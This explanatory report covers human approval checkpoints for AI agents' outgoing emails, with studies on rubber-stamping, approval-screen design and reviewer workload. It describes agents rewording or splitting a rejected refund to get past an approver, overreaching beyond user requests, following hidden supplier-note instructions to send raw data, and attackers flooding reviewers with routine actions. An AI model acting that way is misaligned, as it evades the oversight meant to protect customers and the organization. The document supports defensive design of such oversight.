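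Messages can also go out unapproved when an earlier approval lasts too long or covers too much. After the tenth harmless delivery update, an approver may want to click "always allow". AWS accepts standing permissions for routine operations if they are narrow and revocable, but advises against approving every future operation of a given type. Permission to send a customer the delivery date from their own order record is narrow enough, but permission to send any "emails to customers" would let all of them go out without review. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's case studies, limits permission to edit files to a single session and can ask again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

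An organization should also be slow to waive approval for an action just because people routinely approve it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that even a cautious-looking exemption can be too broad. They tested one on past machine translations that skipped human review for short, low-risk passages that passed automatic checks. People had edited the text in about 63% of the additional cases that the exemption let through. Many of those edits may have been stylistic, but the checks plainly could not assess everything the exemption covered. A much stricter rule, which reused a decision only when the case was identical, saved less than 1% of reviews in code review.

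Even when every message passes review, the conversation as a whole can commit the organization. Suppose a hotel asks the shop for 40 sofas. One approver clears an email confirming that they are in stock, another clears a delivery date, and a third clears "$900 each sounds reasonable". None of them meant to approve a $36,000 sale, but the hotel may think it has one. Refunds can also add up. Five $90 refunds each fall under a $300 limit but total $450. The written rule should count totals per customer and treat any reply to a customer's offer as a possible acceptance. Sending each conversation to a single approver also helps.

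The agent may also try again after a refusal. If an approver rejects a refund email, the agent might call the same money a goodwill credit, split it into two payments or make the offer in the chat. It could do this just because it hasn't reached its goal, without any hostile intent. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. An approver at the shop could choose between "don't send this wording" and "offer this customer no money". After the second choice, the release service would hold any later draft to that customer that mentions a payment.

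Repeated attempts should also have a limit. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested a setting in which software blocked a forbidden call with a warning but allowed the call if the agent repeated it unchanged. This setting is useful for studying how agents respond to warnings, but it would not work as a gate. A stricter setting escalated after three violations of the same rule and ended the run. At the shop, resubmitted drafts should go back to the person who rejected the first one, so that the agent can't reach a more lenient approver by trying again.

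Outsiders can cause any of these failures deliberately by putting text meant to steer the agent in an email, web page or document. If the agent has no access to the credentials, this text can cause nothing worse than a bad draft. The approver still has to recognize the draft as bad, so the gate should not be the only protection against hostile text.

### Tests to run before launch

IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch, because a restriction that appears in the settings may not be in force. Developers can start by asking the agent to send something without approval, but a refusal shows only that the model behaved well that time. They should also attempt the send directly, using the agent's own account and permissions, to check that the system blocks it without relying on the model to refuse.

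| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Send an email and publish a post from the agent's account without approval | Nothing goes out, and the log shows both attempts |
| Change one character, the recipient or an attachment after approval | The release service holds the draft |
| Use an approval twice, or after it has expired | The release service holds the draft |
| Leave a request unanswered | It goes to a second approver, then expires unsent |
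| Reject a draft and let the agent continue | No other version goes out without a new approval, and repeated attempts raise an alert |
| Run a task long enough to trigger compaction | The agent still cannot send without approval |
| Shut down the approval service | Drafts wait, and nothing goes out |
| Change an order's status | No automatic message bypasses the gate |

The shop should repeat the tests whenever the agent gets a new tool or account, since either can open another channel. All test messages should go to addresses and accounts that the shop controls, because if a test fails, the message really goes out.

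## How repeated approvals weaken the person who approves

A gate can pass every test before launch and still let a bad email out, because the release service checks whether Maria Keller approved the draft, not whether she read it. Researchers have measured how well people, mostly programmers and hospital staff, check what they approve. The results give an organization little reason to assume its approvers catch most errors, and suggest that tiredness is only one of several reasons people miss them.

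### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with its programming agent, Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment, where the agent asked for permission before it ran commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

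Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated reviewer, here a separate model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused. The remaining 110 would have got past both. This experiment is also the source of the decline mentioned earlier, from about 17% refused early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

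Fatigue can explain only part of this failure. About five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the command at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain part of the decline.

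Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since the same article announced that automated review would become the default on most Claude Code plans. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose customer database was at risk might have checked more carefully. But people often take more care when they know they're being evaluated. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

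Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This difference supports the experiment's result, but less strongly than it appears to, because users chose their own setting and may have been doing different kinds of work.

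The 13.6% is not an estimate of how many bad press statements a press officer would catch. A command is short and technical, and a reviewer must know the syntax to judge it. A press statement is in ordinary language, but checking its accuracy often requires facts that aren't in the text. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

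### What a high approval rate shows

That earlier post, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so refusals had dropped from 7% to 3%.

Neither figure alone proves that users had stopped reading. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful, that newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or that the two reports counted different prompts.

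Anthropic's better evidence is that users of the same product respond differently to a different kind of request. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a sound one because they would rather do the work another way.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damaged files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without approval. An employee at a furniture shop usually can't switch off the approval checkpoint for outgoing email, but can get the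 same result by clicking "approve" without reading.

### People who asked to decide case by case

If people judge badly in the middle of a busy session, setting rules beforehand might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering invitations and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages, buying a lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

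One group of participants approved or denied every action. The second decided only on the actions an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Approved the public post |
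|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 7 of 34 |
| A model passes on some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 13 of 44 |
| Rules set by the participant | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 15 of 31 who saw the prompt |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which put the decision off until the action came up. The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people asked to approve every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

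The participants who answered the most prompts approved the least overreach, which doesn't fit a simple account in which more prompts lead to less care. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the experiment can't show why the rule-writers were more lenient. The strictest of them may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompts, but that can't account for the whole difference on the public post. Even if all four participants who didn't see that prompt had refused, 15 of 35, or 43%, would have approved the post, compared with 21% of those asked to approve every action. The rule-writers may also have assumed that the rules they had just written had already filtered out anything objectionable.

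Some approvals were reasonable. All 31 rule-writers who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travelers would welcome such a call. But other approvals contradicted answers that participants had given about similar actions before they began. In 56 cases, a participant received a prompt about something they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

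The simulation took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or reputation at risk. Yan recruited the last participants only for the rule-writing group, but the result was similar among those who joined earlier. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control. An organization therefore can't rely on its approvers to notice that a checkpoint has become weak, and a written rule that sends every exception to a manager protects the organization only if the manager sometimes says no.

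### Warnings that are usually wrong

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequences. A familiar example is the warning a browser shows when it can't connect securely to a website. The user can turn back or continue. Pan's *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads* cites a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about secure connections, and half of those who continued took less than two seconds.

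People may do this because they no longer notice a warning they have seen many times. Pan also cites brain-imaging research in which the response in visual areas dropped after the second viewing. But people may also have learned that the warning is usually wrong. Most of the connection errors came from badly configured websites, not attackers, so it was usually right to continue. A new design might help if people have stopped noticing the warning, but if they have learned to distrust it, the designer has to remove the false alarms.

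*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for both effects in a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the centers' record system showed 112 clinicians about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians could accept or override each alert. Overriding an alert resembles clicking "approve" at a checkpoint, because the person dismisses the interruption and carries on.

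Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. They also became 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time.

Time alone didn't have this effect. If clinicians had stopped noticing alerts as they became familiar, responses to a new reminder should have peaked and then declined. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern, and it was for flu vaccinations, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

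The study was observational, and nobody checked which overrides were justified, but its results suggest that needless repetition is especially harmful to an approver. If the furniture shop's gate requires someone to approve the same delivery notice 200 times, that person learns not to read its requests.

### A suggestion that is already on the screen

Automation bias can occur even when the review queue is short. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

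| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions to test how radiologists would respond, so the figures don't measure how radiologists perform with a real product.

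An approver is in a similar position, because the agent's draft is a complete suggested answer. Mitchell and colleagues connect automation bias with anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own. At an ordinary checkpoint, the approver always sees the draft first. Fluent prose may make the problem worse by sounding more certain than the facts justify, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

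Over months, people who approve an agent's work may also lose the skill to do it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. An employee who used to answer refund requests knows the exceptions to the returns policy from applying them. After a year of approving the agent's answers, the same employee may remember fewer of them, and a new hire may never have learned them. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their support from other kinds of automated work, so this effect is plausible for approvers but has not been measured.

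### Errors that seldom appear

When an agent writes well, its approver is looking for errors that are almost never there. In a simulated baggage check cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

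Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to distinguish a target from a harmless item stayed about the same, but they shifted their threshold, the amount of evidence they needed before they reported a target. Professionals shifted theirs about as much as novices did.

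A simplified model shows how much the threshold for rejecting a draft can matter. Suppose the approver gives each draft a score for how wrong it seems. Sound drafts score 0 on average and faulty drafts score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The approver rejects any draft that scores above a chosen threshold. Out of 10,000 drafts, 200 are faulty.

| Threshold | Faulty drafts caught | Faulty drafts missed | Sound drafts rejected | Total mistakes |
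|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 1,587 |
| 1.8 | 116 | 84 | 352 | 436 |
| 2.9 | 37 | 163 | 18 | 181 |

The approver is equally good at recognizing errors in all three rows. A threshold of 2.9 nearly minimizes mistakes, so someone who only wants to be right as often as possible would end up near it, with a catch rate of about 18%. Someone who approved everything without reading would make only slightly more mistakes, 200 in total. An approver can therefore have a low catch rate because they are responding reasonably to the wrong goal. The shop loses much more when a false promise goes out than when a sound email is sent back for a second look, but an approver whose manager counts only wrong decisions has no reason to treat the two mistakes differently.

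The laboratory studies may overstate the effect on approvers. The effect was larger when researchers told people after every item whether they had been right, and approvers seldom get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count borderline items as targets. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. All of these experiments involved searching for something visible, but an approver may have to catch a wrong delivery date, which looks the same as a correct one.

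### Too little time

Time pressure has weaker direct evidence than the other explanations, though it is the most intuitive. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits had no significant effect on how far people shifted their threshold, but they note that tasks with deadlines were often easier in other respects. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients in a year did not accept fewer alerts. However, they had no data on how rushed particular visits were, and a yearly total is a poor measure of that.

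Most of the support comes from interviews. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One admitted to being "more mindless" in a rush, because the work had to get done even if the quality suffered. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A third, who was sometimes very busy, said they might not notice that they had stopped paying attention.

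For outbound statements, part of the problem is lack of time. In the earlier example of 2,000 emails a day, the approver has 14 seconds per email. That is enough to read a short message, but not to also open the order record and compare the amounts, however hard the approver concentrates.

### What is known about people who approve text

A signature can be weak evidence that a text was checked, even when the signer is highly qualified. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a document that cited court decisions that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated. The lawyer and the trial court both had the training to look up the citations, but each may have counted on someone else to do it, as the Sun-Times did with its supplier. Invented references have also got past expert reviewers at leading scientific conferences.

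In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other websites. But "some of the time" can mean once a month, and a survey can't show whether the checks found anything. Kelley and colleagues note that there is little research on how people check AI output in everyday settings.

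In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey of about 990 people, 187 respondents described having to do work that the sender of an AI-written text had skipped, such as verifying its claims. One complained about documents that arrived with a note asking the recipient to check them for accuracy. A customer who receives an unchecked email from a company is also left to verify it, but without access to the company's records.

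The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals, where AI systems draft replies to patients' messages and a clinician decides what to send. Clinicians do not approve these drafts automatically. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City for almost a year and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Across 35 studies of such systems, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that few clinicians used the drafts in practice and that those who did nearly always had to edit them.

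This is very different from the 97% approval rate for commands, possibly because the clinician often knows the patient, is responsible for the reply and can easily write a different one, whereas a programmer who refuses a command may hold up the whole task. But the number of unused drafts doesn't show how well clinicians caught errors. Some may have ignored good drafts because writing their own reply was quicker, and others may have used a draft without noticing a mistake in it.

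Two other hospital studies come closer to measuring a catch rate. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a good result, but errors were common, so the reviewers had every reason to expect one. They may also have had much more time than someone approving routine email. In a separate simulation that the review cites, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note.

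The second study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, checked 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from it removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes, but it shows that a reviewer with some knowledge of the case can correct a plausible invention.

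Omissions may be harder to catch than errors, because the reviewer has to think of what should be there. Six of the 50 drafts left something out. When the same doctors wrote notes for those patients without AI, they omitted the same item 58% of the time, so the omissions may have been unimportant. The risk is greater in a refund offer that doesn't say the customer must return the sofa. Every sentence in the offer is true, so an approver who checks only for false statements will let it through.

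None of these hospital studies observed reviewers checking hundreds of mostly sound messages in one sitting, the situation in which Anthropic's testers did worst, and none involved customer service or press offices. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a writing experiment, planted errors in the AI's plan for a text but left out errors that arise only when the AI turns the plan into a draft. An organization that wants to know how many bad emails its approvers stop will therefore have to measure this itself.

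The closest parallel to a plausible but wrong email may be a silent defect in a program. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people work through programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes faulty code that passed the available checks. Participants readily recognized the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. A wrong price in a well-written email also produces no error message, and the organization usually first learns of it when the customer replies.

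## Giving the approver a decision they can make well

An approver who sees only a well-written email cannot tell that the price in it is wrong. An organization can show the correct price on the same screen, group related work into one decision, and choose approvers who know the subject, have time to check, and gain nothing from approving.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

Programmers face a similar problem when they approve commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of file damage, found that in 31 of them a cause was an approval prompt that did not show what the command would do. In one example prompt, an agent wanted to replace a single word in a file, but the user saw a dense script with error handling and a search command. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to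 run.

The 31 reports are about one in nine of the total, but this doesn't mean that one prompt in nine is uninformative. Most of the reports come from public complaints on the programming site GitHub, and people don't complain about prompts they understood and correctly refused.

The study's remedy is a staging area, where the agent's changes wait until the user has seen which files they affect. An email draft held for approval already works this way, but the approver can't tell from the text whether the facts are right or what the email would commit the organization to.

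Approvers sometimes need to know what the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who sees only the last step.

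In this November 2026 study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
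| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the restriction. The screen also highlighted the earlier steps that supported this description, which the volunteer could open.

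Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organizing those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

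The fuller screens also led people to refuse more harmless requests, about 14 in 100 with the last screen, up from 8 in 100 with the first. In a queue where nearly every draft is sound, most of the extra refusals would delay a good email. The volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than most approvers do, so they had good reason to stay alert.

A summary of consequences can be wrong. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, but in a separate test, the software that produces them detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported the other six as unknown. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias it is supposed to prevent.

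### A screen for an outgoing email

Suppose the furniture shop delivers a damaged sofa and its agent drafts an email offering the customer $150 in credit and a replacement by Friday. Maria Keller, the support manager, has to approve it. Her screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The whole email, with the promises highlighted |
| Sender and recipient | From the support account to the customer on order 8120, no copies, no attachments |
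| What it commits the shop to | A $150 credit and delivery by Friday. With last week's $90 credit, the total for this order is $240 |
| Source for each factual claim | Replacement in stock: warehouse record, 10:31 today. Available for delivery by Friday: **no source found** |
| Differences from the template | Adds a delivery date. Leaves out the condition that the customer returns the damaged sofa |
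| Why it needs approval | Credits above $100 need a support manager |
| Can the shop recall it? | No. It can send a correction but may still owe the credit |

"No source found" is probably the most useful entry, because Keller then knows what to check first. She should be able to open the source for each of the other claims with one click. That source has to be the record that settles the question, such as the price list, not an earlier email that may contain the same mistake, as happened at Who Gives A Crap.

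Comparing the draft with a template helps the approver notice omissions, and the running total shows how small promises add up. Salerno and colleagues found that programmers consider whether they can undo an action, and they recommend that permission prompts include this information. The last row follows that recommendation.

Software should fill in these entries from the shop's records and the frozen draft, because an agent that has misunderstood the case will also describe it wrongly. This is easy for the recipient and the running total but harder for the commitments. A fixed rule can find amounts and dates, but it would miss "sounds reasonable" in a reply to a customer's counteroffer. A language model might recognize that as an acceptance, though not every time. If the software finds nothing, the screen should therefore show "no commitment detected" instead of "no commitment" and keep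 the full text visible.

Adding more information eventually stops helping. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about a third of the programmers said they skim permission requests, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. About 42% sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. The promises and missing sources should therefore appear next to the buttons, while the agent's reasoning can go behind a link. The screen should not recommend approval, because a recommendation gives Keller another answer to agree with before she has formed her own.

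### Approving a plan or a single step

Even with a good approval screen, designers must decide how much work each decision should cover. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single step. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, though the plans may instead be wrong more often.

Neither explanation accounts well for the difference alone. Suppose first that plans and single steps are faulty equally often, that users reject only faulty ones, and that attention explains the whole difference. At least 39% of single steps would then have to be faulty, and users would have to be approving nearly all of them. That is hard to believe, and Anthropic thinks most permission prompts concern safe, routine commands.

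If users pay equal attention to plans and single steps, and catch 60% of the faulty ones, the rejection rates imply that 65% of plans and 5% of single steps are faulty, which is possible. But if they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, they would reject only 13.6% of plans even if every plan were faulty, which is below the actual rate. The second explanation therefore works only if users are much more attentive than the testers were.

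Both calculations leave out rejections of sound plans. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that lets the user choose only "revise" or "approve" when a plan appears, so someone who just wants the work done in another order has to choose "revise". Asking for changes before the work has started also disrupts little, whereas refusing the fortieth command may hold up a task that is nearly finished.

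The most likely explanation is a mixture of all these causes, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributes. An experiment could separate them by putting the same error in a plan for some people and in a single step for others, then comparing how often each group catches it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) used a setup that would suit this experiment, with everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Users edited the agent's plan, and the agent then turned it into actions and presented them one at a time.

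An agent may not follow a plan, even one the approver has read carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. At the shop, a manager might approve the plan "offer a partial refund", and the agent might then write an email that promises the full amount, so someone with authority still has to approve the email.

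A checkpoint partway through the work can save effort. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when one early mistake could have ruined all the later steps. But one participant would rather have done the task alone than check every step. The researchers then wrote a scheduling model that places checks where they minimize the expected total time, including time spent finding and correcting mistakes and redoing work.

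In a second study, 48 people used both the intermediate checks and a single check at the end. They finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 preferred them. These results are about time and preference, so they don't show that people miss fewer errors when they check earlier.

For a long public document, the shop could use two checkpoints. If the agent is writing an article on fire safety in sofas, an expert first approves the list of claims and their sources, and later the finished text. This lets the expert remove a false claim before the agent writes three pages that depend on it.

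Grouping also helps when many messages share the same content. Suppose the shop has to tell 500 customers about a faulty sofa leg, and the approver has half an hour. Approving each email separately would leave less than four seconds per email. If software checks that the emails differ only in the name and order number, the approver can spend the half hour reviewing the text and the recipient list, then approve them together.

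Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing a "logical unit of work" together, such as the messages in one negotiation. If a shop's agent is negotiating with a hotel, an approver who sees the hotel's stock inquiry, the delivery date and the price on one screen is more likely to notice that the shop is about to sell 40 sofas. A button that approves 500 different replies at once would not offer this benefit.

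### Choosing who approves

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend role separation, meaning the approver should not benefit when the agent's output goes out. A salesperson on commission gains from a generous offer at the shop's expense. A support employee whose manager counts closed tickets has a weaker form of the same conflict, because rejecting a draft leaves a ticket open. Passing the draft to a teammate with the same target would do little to remove the conflict.

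But the person with something to gain often knows the case best. The salesperson may have spent an hour with the hotel's owner and know which discount would secure the order. The shop can let the salesperson add those facts to the record and have a pricing manager make the decision.

An approver can also have too much reason to refuse. A compliance officer who gets blamed for every bad email but never for a late one will hold back many sound drafts. Managers should count sound drafts held back as well as bad ones approved, and weigh each mistake by the harm it does. In a one-person business, the roles can't be separated, but separation is also less necessary because the owner who profits from a sale also bears the consequences of a bad promise.

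Approvers need to know the subject, but expertise alone gives limited protection against errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. According to the medical information service Epocrates, they submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

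This simulation is small, with only four errors, but it resembles approving email more closely than the experiments with commands do. It suggests that qualified people with a short queue catch about one in three errors. The physicians could presumably have recognized many of these errors if someone had pointed them out, so even an expert approver needs a screen that shows where to look.

Expertise is also specific. A manager who knows the returns policy may know nothing about fire safety. If whoever is free takes the next draft from a shared queue, the shop loses the benefit of having experts. The software should send each kind of statement to people who understand it and have the authority to approve it.

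Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, shifts and rotation to limit fatigue. Rotation can include doing some of the work without AI. For example, an approver might answer refund requests by hand one morning a week to stay in practice with the policy. Mitchell and colleagues do not test these suggestions on people who approve agents' messages.

Rotating approvers can conflict with keeping each conversation with a single approver, but the shop can reduce the conflict by changing approvers between conversations. If a negotiation lasts for weeks, the next approver needs a list of everything the shop has already promised.

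### A simulation of an overloaded reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how many decisions a gate should send to one person. No human subjects took part. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

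**reliability = the larger of 20% and (100% − 2% × reviews beyond capacity)**

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onward.

Turan had software and a language model score the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying a program. Turan judged that 83 of these actions needed approval or should not run at all. Actions that scored above a chosen cutoff went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. A lower cutoff therefore gave the reviewer more actions to check but let fewer dangerous ones run unseen.

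| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions to send for the safest result | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer did better when some actions never reached them. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that the reviewer gets tired, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also optimistic. The best shares in the table do not apply to an email queue, because two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous.

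The results also depend on having only one reviewer. By the same formula, three reviewers, each with a capacity of 50, could split all 125 actions and miss nothing. The simulation therefore supports limiting how much one person reviews, but it does not show that an organization should review less.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many routine ones. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the gate sent 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action until the attacker had added about 100 routine ones. Someone could try this on the furniture shop by sending dozens of ordinary refund requests before a fraudulent one.

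### A staffing example

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's agent writes 600 drafts a day, 12 of them bad, and that a proper check takes 3 minutes. Checking all 600 would take 30 hours.

An approver who reads 600 email drafts in eight hours has 48 seconds for each. If 12 of the drafts are bad and the approver catches 10% of those, they stop 1.2 a day on average. Now suppose software sends the approver only the 60 riskiest drafts, which include 9 of the 12 bad ones. Checking these takes 3 hours. If the approver is attentive and catches 60% of the bad drafts they see, they stop 5.4 a day on average. The number of bad emails sent falls from 10.8 to 6.6 a day, even though nobody reads the other 540 drafts.

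This improvement depends on how well the software selects drafts and how many errors the approver then catches. The last column of this table uses the physicians' catch rate of about a third.

| Bad drafts among the 60 | Stopped at a 60% catch rate | Stopped at a 33% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.2, the average if the software picks at random | 0.7 | 0.4 |

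With only 2 bad drafts among the 60, the attentive approver does no better than the overloaded one who saw everything. At the physicians' catch rate, the selection has to include about 4 of the 12 for the attentive approver to match the overloaded one.

Software that selects drafts for review can miss most of the errors without anyone noticing. Suppose it picks 60 of 600 drafts by looking for large amounts and angry customers, but on the day after a policy change most of the errors are in calm answers to ordinary questions. The approver reads the 60 carefully, finds almost nothing wrong and concludes that the agent is doing well. Somebody has to read some of the other 540 to discover the problem.

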